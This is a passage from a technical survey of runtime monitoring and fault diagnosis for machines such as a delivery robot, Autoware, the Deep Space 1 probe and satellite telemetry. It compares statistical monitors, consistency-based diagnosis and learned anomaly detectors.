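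A decade later, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) tested the idea more realistically on Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies and researchers use on real vehicles. Autoware's controller steers a car towards a series of waypoints. Ishii modelled this as a simpler robot that drives along an arc to one waypoint, and proved that the robot stays within a set distance of the arc and arrives at an acceptable speed. Ishii also proved that there is always some sequence of commands that gets the robot to the waypoint. Ishii then wrote the monitor by hand and ran it on recorded data from 163 simulated driving tasks in the Shinjuku district of Tokyo.

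Ishii divided each trip into overlapping segments, each ending when the car reached or passed the waypoint it had been aiming for at the start. The results below are for tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

| Result for the segment | Simple simulator | AWSIM, with a physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| Proof's starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All checks passed, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
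| All checks passed, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A check failed, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A check failed, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row is the most encouraging. Ishii tried 42 combinations of tolerances in both simulators, and the car reached its waypoint in every segment that passed all the checks. The proofs did not guarantee this, because they show only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will choose them. When a segment failed a check at these tolerances, the car went on to miss its waypoint 84% of the time in the simple simulator and 90% of the time in AWSIM.

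The study injected no faults, however, so its results show how well the verified model fits working software but give no detection delay for a broken car. Even with working software, the proof did not apply to 16% of segments in one simulator and 23% in the other. Trips in the simple simulator averaged slightly more than one segment with a failed check. If every failed check triggered a fallback, passengers would probably find the car unusable. Ishii ran the checks after the trips and left their use for live intervention to future work.

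### Scoring a model's predictions

Hard limits do not suit every part of a machine. Suppose the verified model gives the latch on the delivery robot's parcel hatch a 5% chance of jamming on each attempt to close it. One jam does not contradict the model, and neither do two in a row. If the latch wears until it jams 20% of the time, the fault shows only in the frequency of jams.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, deal with models of this kind. By "alignment" they mean that a model fits reality, not that an AI system has the right goals. Before each step, their monitor uses the model to assign a probability to every possible next state. After the step, it gives the prediction a score. One option is the Brier score, which is the sum over all outcomes of

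(predicted probability − what happened)²

where "what happened" is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. When the latch closes, the score is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. When it jams, the score is 0.95² + 0.95², or 1.805. The average is 0.095 if the latch jams 5% of the time and 0.365 if it jams 20% of the time.

The monitor reports an interval for the average expected score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be misleading because its error rate applies to a single planned check of the data. The monitor checks after every step, and with enough checks an ordinary interval will eventually exclude the true value. Henzinger and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each step, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value at their step. The monitor can therefore run indefinitely and raise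 an alarm at any step without exceeding its error limit, but the intervals have to be wider. By the paper's formula, the interval for the worn latch would exclude 0.095 after roughly 260 attempts.

An average score is hard to interpret by itself. A perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5, which is worse than the score of the poor model of the worn latch, because coin tosses are harder to predict. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also built a monitor that compares the model with a reference model on the same data. The reference might be an older, more cautious model, or one that treats every possible next state as equally likely.

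Tests of the monitor used eight standard probabilistic models, including communication protocols and a simulated die, with deliberately corrupted probabilities. When the probabilities were inverted, so that rare events became common, the monitor needed between 33 and 54 observations on average to rate the corrupted model worse than the equal-likelihood assumption. Milder corruption was harder to detect. With a little random noise in the probabilities, the monitor selected the true model after 71 to 105 observations in five of the eight cases, and reached no decision within 1,000 observations in the other three.

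The monitor is fast enough for most machines. On a laptop processor, an update took about 0.2 milliseconds with 10 possible outcomes and 0.26 milliseconds with a million. The monitor stores only three running numbers.

A weighted version gives more importance to transitions that matter for safety. In the delivery robot, these might include leaving the parked mode without a command, which is how a slipping parking lock would appear. In a small example with an unsafe state, the weighted monitor distinguished a wrong model from the true one sooner than the unweighted monitor. All these monitors assume the system's state is fully visible. The tests used corrupted models, not physical faults.

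### Betting against the model

Henzinger and colleagues estimate how well a model predicts. A monitor that only has to decide whether to reject the model can often decide much sooner. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka and colleagues treat this decision as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it stakes all its wealth and assigns a payoff to each possible outcome. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the outcome that occurred.

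The bets must be fair, meaning that the average payoff is at most 1 if the model is right. For the latch, the monitor could set a payoff of 4 for a jam and 0.842 for a successful closure. If jams occur 5% of the time, the average payoff is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842, which is about 1. If they occur 20% of the time, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.14 per attempt on average.

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that if the model is right, the probability of *ever* reaching this threshold is at most α. To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Because every bet is fair when the model is right, its average wealth across runs can never exceed 1. If more than 5% of runs ended with a wealth of at least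 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1.

With these payoffs, the wealth of a monitor watching the worn latch reaches 20 after about 21 attempts, compared with about 260 for the confidence sequence. The comparison favours the bet because its payoffs are the best ones for a latch that jams exactly 20% of the time, whereas a real monitor has to learn good payoffs as it goes.

A betting monitor limits false alarms more strictly than CUSUM, which limits only how often they occur, because it has at least a 95% chance of never raising one. But this protection slows detection when a fault begins late. The bet above loses money while the latch is healthy, and after 1,000 attempts the logarithm of the wealth has fallen to about −94. If the latch then wears out, the monitor needs about 690 further attempts to raise an alarm instead of 21.

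Kurečka and colleagues note that the same bets can also detect changes that begin partway through a run. The detector can start a new bet at every step, much as CUSUM resets its total to zero. But each new bet adds another chance of a false alarm, so the 5% limit no longer covers the whole run. Most physical faults begin partway through a machine's life, so this version matters more for fault detection than the basic one. The paper's experiments do not test it, because the model in them is wrong from the first step.

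### A windy line

The paper's main example is an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. According to an exact model, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and the other way with probability 0.25. To allow for error, the designers widen the 0.75 to a range from 0.65 to 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both of which are outside the range.

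Suppose the agent always moves right. The monitor sets a payoff of 1.1 if the agent arrives and 0.4 if it slips. This bet must be fair for every probability in the range, and the most favourable one for the bettor is 0.85. The average payoff is then 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

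per step. At α = 0.05 the wealth has to reach 20, and ln 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm comes after about 67 steps.

A bet with a higher average payoff can still be a worse bet. The monitor could set a payoff of 1/0.85, or about 1.18, for arriving and nothing for slipping. This bet is also fair, and its average payoff in the wind is about 1.12, compared with 1.065 for the first bet. But a single slip would reduce the monitor's wealth to zero, so the alarm would come after 19 steps in 38% of runs and never in the rest.

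### Which information the monitor uses

For this type of model, Kurečka and colleagues prove that any monitor within the false alarm limit can be matched by a betting monitor that never raises the alarm later. The theorem does not provide the right bets, so the betting monitor has to learn them from what it observes. Their next comparison shows how much its performance depends on the information it uses. Here the line has 13 cells, and the agent chooses to go left 90% of the time.

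| What the bets depend on | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after the move | 350 |
| The score of the model's prediction | 1,200 |
| Each combination of cell, action and next cell separately | 2,100 |

The first row is a benchmark that no real monitor can match. The slowest monitor could eventually learn the ideal bets, but it has to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell, even though the wind is the same everywhere. The monitor that uses positions can learn one general rule, that the agent ends up further right than the model predicts.

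The scoring monitor, based on Henzinger and colleagues' method, has few quantities to estimate, but it receives only the probability that the model gave to the outcome, not the direction the agent moved. With the wind, moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. If the agent chooses left and right equally often, these average to exactly the 75% that the model predicts. The average Brier score is then 0.375 with or without the wind, so the scores won't provide reliable evidence of the wind, however much data the monitor collects.

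The effects of a real fault could cancel out in the same way. If a bent axle pulled the delivery robot to the right, its right turns would succeed more often than expected and its left turns less often. A monitor that checked only how often turns succeeded overall might miss the fault. Giving the monitor the direction of each error as well would solve this, but designers have to choose such features before they know what the fault will be.

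Kurečka and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with 925 instances. Each instance paired one of 23 simulated environments with a model that was correct or wrong in a particular way. Some models allowed a range of probabilities. They recorded 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each instance. Their own monitor divides its starting wealth among 300 betting rules with randomly chosen settings. The successful rules gradually accumulate most of the wealth, so the monitor learns which bets work.

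In the 148 instances where the model was correct or its range included the truth, false alarms stayed below 5% for every monitor tested. Of the 210,221 runs in which a reference monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm, the new monitor missed 5.0%, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the one that learned each transition separately. The new monitor was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of runs, slower in 11.6%, and tied in most of the rest.

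Giving the monitor better information improved detection more than improving its bets did. In the windy environments, the new monitor detected the fault in nearly twice as many runs when it used the agent's coordinates as when it didn't, and in three times as many as the score-based monitor, which missed 66%. This is good evidence for including physical quantities such as position, but the researchers knew that the fault was a wind and chose coordinates that would reveal it. For a fault that nobody has described, the benefit would depend on luck or on choosing a broad set of features.

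### The cost of a wider range

Allowing a range of probabilities prevents alarms about small, harmless model errors, but each bet must then be fair for every probability in the range, including the one closest to the faulty behaviour. A wider range therefore requires lower payoffs for outcomes that a fault makes more common.

The agent that always moves right, whose moves actually succeed 95% of the time, shows the size of the effect. The table gives the average time to an alarm for the best possible fair bet at α = 0.05. For the range in the paper, this is 59 steps, slightly fewer than the 67 for the simple bet above.

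| Success rates the model allows | Growth per step | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 75% only | 0.144 | 21 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.094 | 32 |
| 65% to 85% | 0.051 | 59 |
| 60% to 90% | 0.017 | 179 |
| 55% to 95% | 0 | never |

In the last row, the range includes the windy behaviour, so no fair bet can make money from it. This is harmless if the safety proof covers the whole range, because the proof still applies in the wind. A fault just outside the range is more difficult. In the fourth row, the real success rate is only five percentage points above the limit, and even the best monitor takes 179 steps to detect the difference, although the proof was invalid from the first step.

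## Locating a fault that has no description

An alarm from any of these monitors shows that the delivery robot no longer fits its model, but not which part is faulty. The right response often depends on the part. If the wheel sensor is wrong, the robot can drive home using satellite positions, but if the brake is worn, it needs to slow down regardless of which sensor it uses. A single residual cannot distinguish these cases, but several readings that depend on different parts can narrow the search, even when nobody has described the fault.

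### Conflicts and diagnoses

Consistency-based diagnosis starts with a rule for how each part behaves when it is healthy. If the rules together contradict the readings, at least one part is not following its rule. A diagnostic program then looks for the smallest sets of rules it could drop to make the rest agree with the readings. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines the method in logic. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that used it to troubleshoot digital circuits.

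The delivery robot might have these four rules:

- **Motor (M):** it produces the commanded acceleration, and no force when it is off.
- **Brake (B):** it produces the commanded deceleration, and does not drag when released.
- **Wheel sensor (W):** its reading equals the true speed.
- **Satellite position sensor (P):** the speed calculated from its successive positions equals the true speed.

Suppose noise is too small to matter. The robot starts from rest on level ground, and the controller commands 1 m/s² for two seconds. With a healthy motor and brake, the speed should be 2.0 m/s. The satellite sensor reads 2.0 m/s, but the wheel sensor reads 1.5 m/s because it is missing a quarter of its pulses.

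A conflict set is a set of parts that cannot all be healthy, given the readings. One conflict set here is {W, P}, because the two sensors give different speeds. The other is {M, B, W}, because a healthy motor and brake would bring the robot to 2.0 m/s, and a healthy wheel sensor would then read 2.0, which it does not. The set {M, B, P} is not a conflict, because P's reading matches the speed that a healthy motor and brake would produce.

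Every conflict set contains at least one faulty part, so a diagnosis must include a part from each. A set that does this is a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any part would leave some conflict unexplained. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. The wheel sensor belongs to both conflicts, so {W} is a diagnosis. If the wheel sensor is healthy, the satellite sensor must be faulty to explain {W, P}, and either the motor or the brake must be faulty to explain {M, B, W}. The diagnoses are therefore {W}, {M, P} and {B, P}.

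The pairs stay on the list because a set is "minimal" if none of its parts is unnecessary, even when another set has fewer parts. For {B, P} to be correct, a dragging brake would have to hold the robot at 1.5 m/s while the satellite sensor erred by exactly the amount that hides the drag. That is possible, but a single bad sensor is a much better guess.

In Reiter's notation, a diagnosis is a minimal set of parts Δ for which the following statements are consistent:

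SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

SD is the description of the system, OBS is the set of observations, and AB(c) means that part c is abnormal. The wheel sensor's rule is ¬AB(W) → reading = true speed. If the sensor is abnormal, this rule places no restriction on its reading, so the method needs no description of the fault. The program found {W} without any information about pulses, and it would not need a new rule for a sensor that sticks or reports random numbers.

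Correct readings can also help locate a fault. In de Kleer and Williams's main example, three multipliers feed two adders. Both outputs should be 12, but one is 10. The middle multiplier feeds both adders, so it cannot be the only faulty part, because then both outputs would be wrong. Four diagnoses remain. In the two most likely, only one part is faulty, either a multiplier or the adder it feeds. The program then recommends measuring the value on the wire between those two parts, since that should leave the least uncertainty on average.

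Four parts form only 16 possible sets, but 50 form more than 10¹⁵. Working from conflicts avoids testing every set, though the search is easy to get wrong. Reiter's original algorithm could miss diagnoses, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson published a correction in 1989.

### Absurd diagnoses and the unknown mode

Now suppose the wheel sensor works and the brake is worn. The robot is travelling at 2.0 m/s when the controller turns off the motor and brakes fully for half a second. The speed should fall to 1.0 m/s, but both sensors read 1.3 m/s. The conflict sets are {M, B, W} and {M, B, P}, so the diagnoses are {B}, {M} and {W, P}. The first is correct, and the other two are a motor that keeps pushing and two sensors that are wrong by the same amount.

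If both sensors had instead shown the speed rising to 2.3 m/s, {B} would still be a diagnosis, because dropping the brake's rule allows the brake to do anything, even push the robot forwards, which no brake can do. De Kleer and Williams later pointed out that most programs of this kind treated a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to stay lit forever without electricity. Collins (1994) similarly complained in *Process-Based Diagnosis* that earlier methods either depended on fault models or tended to produce unintuitive results.

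Designers can remove some absurd diagnoses by adding rules that hold even for faulty parts, such as "a brake never speeds the robot up". In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), de Kleer and Williams proposed a more general remedy. Their program, Sherlock, gives each part a healthy mode, a mode for each known fault and an unknown mode. The unknown mode makes no predictions, so no reading can contradict it.

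Each mode has a prior probability, which is its probability before Sherlock uses any readings. For each combination of modes, Sherlock multiplies the priors together, then multiplies the result by a factor for each reading. The factor is 1 if the combination predicts the reading, 0 if it contradicts the reading, and 1/m if it makes no prediction and there are m possible readings.

Suppose the robot's only known fault is a worn brake, which slows the robot less than commanded and has a prior of 0.01. Every part also has an unknown mode with a prior of 0.001. The designers divide the possible results of a stop into four: the speed falls too little, falls as expected, falls too much or rises. When both sensors show that the speed fell too little, the calculation is as follows, leaving out the priors of the healthy parts, which are all close to 1.

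| Explanation | Prior | Factor for the readings | Probability after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brake | 0.01 | 1 | 95.2% |
| Unknown brake fault | 0.001 | 1/4 | 2.4% |
| Unknown motor fault | 0.001 | 1/4 | 2.4% |
| Unknown faults in both sensors | 0.000001 | 1/16 | 0.0006% |

If the speed rises instead, the probability of a worn brake drops to zero because that fault contradicts the readings. An unknown brake fault and an unknown motor fault then have a probability of almost 50% each. A program that modelled only the worn brake would have no valid explanation, but this one can still report an unlisted fault and identify the brake and motor as the parts to inspect.

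Designers largely have to guess the prior for the unknown mode, which is the method's weak point. If they raised all the unknown priors to 0.01, the worn brake's probability after the original stop would fall from 95% to 67%, and the motor's would rise to 17%. The brake would still be the best part to inspect first, but the diagnosis would be much less certain.

A new fault can also resemble a known one. In de Kleer and Williams's example, a chain of three logic gates gives a wrong output, and each gate has a 2.7% chance of being in its unknown mode. After a second test gives a result that the known faults predict, that chance falls to 1.4%. An unlisted fault that produced the same outputs would therefore look less likely as the tests continued.

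Adding modes also enlarges the search. With k modes for each of n parts, there are kⁿ combinations. Sherlock therefore concentrates on the most probable combinations, usually about five, and ignores any less than a hundredth as likely as the most probable one. De Kleer and Williams tested it on circuits with up to 400 gates and four modes per gate.

### Livingstone aboard Deep Space 1

Williams later helped develop Livingstone, diagnosis software that NASA tested in space in May 1999. It was part of Remote Agent, an experimental program that planned and carried out activities aboard the Deep Space 1 probe. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains how Livingstone worked. When Remote Agent sent a command to turn on the camera, for example, Livingstone used its model to predict that the switch sensor and the current sensor would both show the camera on. If they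 did not, it looked for the most likely component failures that fitted the readings. It then used the same model to suggest the least demanding recovery, such as resetting a device, repeating the command or switching to a backup.

The models described the readings in broad categories, such as on and off, and left out most of the detail of how each device worked, so engineers did not have to restructure the models whenever they learned more about a device.

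The operations team simulated four failures during the experiment. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the test scenarios, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported most of the outcomes:

- On 17 May, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent tried several more times to turn it off, according to Rayman, in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, and then made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use.
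- On 21 May, an electronics unit appeared to fail. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares the repair, which was to reactivate the unit, to rebooting a frozen computer.
- A sensor then gave a false reading, and Remote Agent correctly identified the sensor as faulty, not the device it measured. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* likens this to working out whether a car's warning light means a bad engine or a bad light. HAKUTO-R's software got a similar choice wrong when it rejected a working altimeter.
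- The last simulated failure was in one of the small thrusters.

The experiment met all its objectives. It showed that this type of diagnosis could run on a real spacecraft's limited computer and choose correctly among modelled failures. But the team had chosen the failures in advance and tested Livingstone on the ground in hundreds of the most likely failure situations, so the four successes are weak evidence of how it would handle faults that nobody has described.

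Two unplanned problems are more relevant, and people had to investigate the cause of both. On 18 May, Remote Agent failed to stop the ion engine on schedule because two of its processes were waiting for each other, which had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. Engineers found the cause later that day. On 21 May, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state. Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's start-up, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the real one. Nayak and colleagues describe this as outside the experiment's scope, and the mismatch was harmless.

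NASA later tested a second version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing One satellite. According to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004), the software diagnosed failures involving the satellite's power, recorder and camera cover, but these were simulated too.

### Diagnosis while the machine runs

Reiter's definition applies to a single set of observations, but a monitor receives new readings at every step. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) combines monitoring and diagnosis in one language. A LOLA program consists of streams, which have one value per time step, and equations that connect them. The robot's speed readings would be one stream. Each part also gets a stream for whether it is abnormal, and a constraint solver finds the combinations of normal and abnormal parts that fit the readings.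 A reading can be a range, such as 1.9 to 2.1 m/s, so the method can handle noisy sensors.

Designers choose how many past steps a diagnosis must explain. In one version of the method, each part is either healthy or faulty throughout those steps, which suits a worn brake. Another version lets a part's state change at every step, which suits a brake that overheats and recovers.

Hipler and colleagues tested the method on two standard circuits, with 6 and 14 components, by forcing the output of one component at a time to "false". In the smaller circuit, the list of diagnoses included the true fault whenever its effects had appeared within the window. The larger circuit has memory, so errors can persist from one step to the next. In that circuit, the method was guaranteed to locate the fault only if the fault had started within the window. Otherwise, an error left over from before the window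 could explain the readings without any component being faulty now.

The method was slow even on these small circuits. With fixed states, it took up to 0.78 seconds per step to explain the current step and 31 earlier ones in the smaller circuit, and up to 1.1 seconds with 9 earlier steps in the larger one. It was much slower when states could change. For one fault in the smaller circuit, it took up to 8.7 seconds with 5 earlier steps and up to 136 seconds with 12. The delivery robot has only 0.1 seconds between readings, so it would have to run the diagnosis occasionally or after an alarm, as Hipler and colleagues suggest. They do not report how many false diagnoses appeared alongside the true one, which matters to anyone who has to act on the list.

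A large system has many rules to check, and most have nothing to do with a particular failure. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) reduces the work by giving each part a contract, which states what the part guarantees and under which assumptions. The robot's brake, for example, might guarantee the commanded deceleration as long as its temperature stays below 150 °C. If the brake is weak at 100 °C, it has broken its contract, but at 180 °C the assumption no longer holds, so the search moves on to whatever made the brake overheat.

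Their software combines the contracts into one for the whole system and records which statements about the parts lead to each system-level guarantee. When the system breaks a guarantee, engineers can trace the failure back through a log of the run. They need a complete log to be sure of finding the faulty part, and they cannot find faults that cancel each other out, because these faults break no system-level guarantee.

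Graebener and colleagues based their main example on Alice, a self-driving car that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 race. As Alice braked at a junction, its laser scanners tilted towards the ground and briefly stopped detecting the waiting cars. When the scanners detected the cars again, the software treated them as new arrivals and drove Alice into the junction ahead of them. The method traced the failure to the perception system after checking 50 of 656 statements. However, 600 were unrelated guarantees that the researchers had added as distractions. The method can therefore skip irrelevant statements, but it checked most of the 56 relevant ones.

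### Faults outside the list of parts

The perception system had broken its contract, because it missed the cars even though visibility was good. But no part had to be broken for this to happen. The description left out the connection between braking and the angle of the scanners. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that a broken contract can mean either that the part failed or that the contract left out a relevant condition. Replacing Alice's scanners would probably not have prevented the same behaviour at the next junction.

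Kuhn and de Kleer, in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, call this a hidden interaction fault, in which every part meets its specification but the system as a whole fails. Designers can treat a wire as a part with its own rule, so the method can find a broken connection that is in the model. An unintended connection, such as a short circuit between two cables, is harder to find because designers have to think of it before they can write a rule that excludes it.

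The probabilities are wrong if faults share a cause. In the table above, unknown faults in both sensors have a prior of 0.001 × 0.001, which assumes that the sensors fail independently. De Kleer and Williams make the same assumption and admit that it is sometimes unfounded. Both sensors might use one power supply, with a 0.001 probability of a fault that disturbs both. The probability that they fail together would then be about 1,000 times the prior in the table. Designers can add the power supply to the model as a separate part, but only if they know that it matters.

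The program can also blame healthy parts if its rule for healthy behaviour is wrong. On the 3.5-degree downhill slope that mimics the worn brake, it would again list {B}, {M} and {W, P}, and all three diagnoses would be wrong. De Kleer and Williams state that troubleshooting assumes the model is correct and attributes every difference between the model and the observations to a faulty part. They contrast this with developing a theory, where a scientist takes the observations as correct and changes the model.

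Designers can partly correct this by listing assumptions alongside the parts. If "the ground is level" had its own entry, the program could drop that assumption and report the slope as a possible explanation. This takes little work and would make many diagnoses less misleading. But, like the other remedies, it works only for assumptions that somebody has written down.

The method rarely gives a clear sign that its description is wrong. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists unless the description contradicts the observations no matter which parts are faulty. If all four of the robot's parts may behave in any way, almost any readings have a diagnosis. Stanley warns that a program that allows several faults at once may report a novel fault as a group of known ones, which may match the symptoms exactly. When a diagnosis requires several unrelated faults at once, engineers should therefore check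 the description before replacing any parts.

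## Detectors that learn normal behaviour from data

Most of the methods so far start with a hand-written model. One line of arithmetic was enough for the delivery robot's speed, but it is much harder to write equations for how a hundred temperatures and currents on a satellite vary together over a year, or for what a robot's camera should show while the robot folds a towel. A learned detector gets its model of normal behaviour from recordings instead. This saves the modelling work and, like consistency-based diagnosis, requires no description of any fault, but it defines normal behaviour as whatever the recordings contain.

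### Forecasts, reconstructions and distances

Telemetry is the stream of readings that a machine reports about itself, such as speeds, temperatures and currents. A forecasting detector uses it in three steps:

1. Engineers train a program, usually a neural network, to predict the next reading in healthy recordings from the readings and commands just before it.
2. While the machine runs, the detector subtracts each forecast from the actual reading.
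3. It smooths these errors and raises an alarm when they exceed a threshold chosen from healthy data.

The forecaster's error is a residual from a learned model, so CUSUM and similar tests can add it up as before. For the worn brake, a forecaster trained on good stops would give the same residual as the hand-written model.

However, the recent readings can also hide the fault. If the training data includes hills and heavy parcels, the network may learn to predict that the latest measured deceleration will continue. After a few steps of weak braking, it forecasts more weak braking, and the forecast error disappears. The low-gain observer had a similar problem when it adjusted to a faulty speed sensor.

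A reconstruction detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from them. Those numbers cannot represent every possible combination of readings, so the network relies on relationships that hold in the healthy data. It rebuilds readings badly when they break those relationships.

Suppose the robot records two numbers for each stop, the average deceleration the controller commanded and the average the robot achieved. In a healthy stop they are equal, apart from noise. The simplest autoencoder therefore stores their mean and uses it to rebuild both. If the worn brake achieves 1.4 m/s² when the controller commands 2.0, the autoencoder stores 1.7 and rebuilds both numbers as 1.7. Each is off by 0.3, so the overall error is 0.42 if the detector measures the straight-line distance between the recorded and rebuilt pairs.

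The third kind of detector stores the healthy readings themselves and measures how far each new reading is from the nearest of them. The table compares this detector with the autoencoder, assuming that the healthy recordings include many gentle stops, up to 1.5 m/s², but no hard ones.

| Stop | Commanded (m/s²) | Achieved (m/s²) | Reconstruction error | Distance from healthy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
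| Gentle, healthy brake | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle, worn brake | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Hard, worn brake | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Hard, healthy brake | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The distance detector gives its highest score to a hard stop with a perfect brake, because it has no earlier hard stops for comparison. The autoencoder avoids this mistake only because the relationship is linear and stays linear beyond the training data. Neural networks learn more complicated curves, which are often inaccurate outside the range of their training data, so real reconstruction detectors can raise the same false alarm.

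All three ideas have a long history. NASA's Inductive Monitoring System, from the early 2000s, grouped healthy spacecraft readings into clusters and measured how far new readings were from the nearest cluster. In 2018, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory published Telemanom, a neural network that forecast telemetry from the Curiosity rover and an Earth-observing satellite. Josiah Wong and colleagues later used reconstruction errors to detect anomalies in mobile robots that handle objects.

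### Faults in the training data and healthy surprises

Suppose the robot's brake had already worn to 85% of its full strength when the engineers collected the "healthy" recordings, and nobody noticed. The autoencoder then learns that the achieved deceleration is 0.85 times the commanded one, so a brake at 85% produces no error. At a command of 2.0 m/s², a brake that has worn further, to 70%, gives an error of 0.23. A new brake, which achieves the full 2.0 m/s², also gives an error of 0.23. The detector can't distinguish the repair from the worsening fault because it measures only how far the behaviour is from its recordings.

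The detector also raises alarms when a healthy machine meets new circumstances, like the first hard stop. A satellite that enters the Earth's shadow for longer than usual gets colder and draws more from its batteries, and a detector trained on a few sunny months may flag every reading. Engineers usually respond by retraining the detector on newer data. This reduces false alarms, but the detector, like the Banshee's self-adjusting model, can then learn slow wear as normal. Suppose the robot's detector relearns from each month's recordings and raises an alarm only when the brake is 10 percentage points weaker than it learned. A brake that loses 5 points a month will be at half strength after ten months without ever triggering the alarm.

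It is sensible to keep one detector that is trained on data from just after a thorough inspection and never retrained. It will raise more false alarms as conditions change, but it can reveal a drift that the updated detector has learned to treat as normal.

### The European Space Agency's benchmark

Researchers need recordings of real anomalies to test such detectors, and operators rarely release them. According to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026), ESA published the first large set of real satellite telemetry with carefully annotated anomalies. The benchmark contains 176 channels of readings from two missions. A detector must find anomalies in 105 of these channels and can use the other 71 as supporting evidence.

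*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) includes all three kinds of detector: its own version of Telemanom for forecasting, the autoencoder DC-VAE-ESA for reconstruction, and a nearest-neighbour method, which it includes only for subsets.

Much of the later work uses a score called F0.5, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that match a real anomaly, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector finds. The formula is

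F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.78, while one with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.55. The benchmark therefore favours detectors that raise few false alarms. This suits operators who must investigate each alarm, but it is less suitable for a machine that could crash because of a missed fault. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it overlaps with the real anomaly at any point, so detecting an anomaly sooner does not raise the score. The benchmark's own version of the score also penalises detectors for flagging long healthy periods.

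*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) reports top-tier results in a challenge that ESA built on the benchmark. Its software searches the data for characteristic short shapes and combines several layers of detectors. It was engineered specifically for the first mission, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on another spacecraft.

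*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) sets stricter conditions, closer to those of a new mission. Its detector learns without annotated anomalies and runs without a graphics processor. It learns from the telemetry month by month, in chronological order, so it never uses future data. It sets its thresholds with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large values. Monthly learning lets the detector follow seasonal changes, but the detector could also learn to treat a slow fault as normal, as the robot's detector did.

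ESA anonymised the telemetry, so none of these detectors can use the physics of the spacecraft. An engineer who knew that one channel was a battery voltage and another a heater current could write a rule connecting them. The benchmark measures how much software can learn from the numbers alone. An operations team would probably do better by combining a learned detector with a few such rules.

### Robots that learn their movements

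Learning can also replace the model inside the controller. A learned policy is a neural network, usually trained on human demonstrations, that turns observations directly into movements. Vision-language-action models are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the carrot in the bowl", and output the movements of a robot arm. Many contain no explicit physical model, so a detector has no predicted reading to compare with the measured one.

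These policies also fail often. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80% to 90% on tasks from a model's training and 30% to 60% on new ones. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the policy itself. These mostly detect task failures, such as a dropped cup, rather than faulty parts.

*SAFE* detects failures from the policy's internal activity. At each step, the last layer of the policy produces a long list of numbers, from which the policy computes its next movements. A small second network converts this list into a failure score, adding less than a millisecond per step. When the researchers plotted the lists in two dimensions, those from failing attempts at different tasks gathered in the same region. In one attempt, the list moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot.

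*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful attempts. Its best version learns to transform observations from those attempts into a bell-shaped cloud of points centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation should land far from the centre, and its score is the squared distance. Training only on successes avoids having to collect examples of every failure, but an unfamiliar observation doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is failing. A general-purpose robot is meant to attempt new tasks, and a detector that treats novelty as failure repeats the mistake made with the healthy hard stop.

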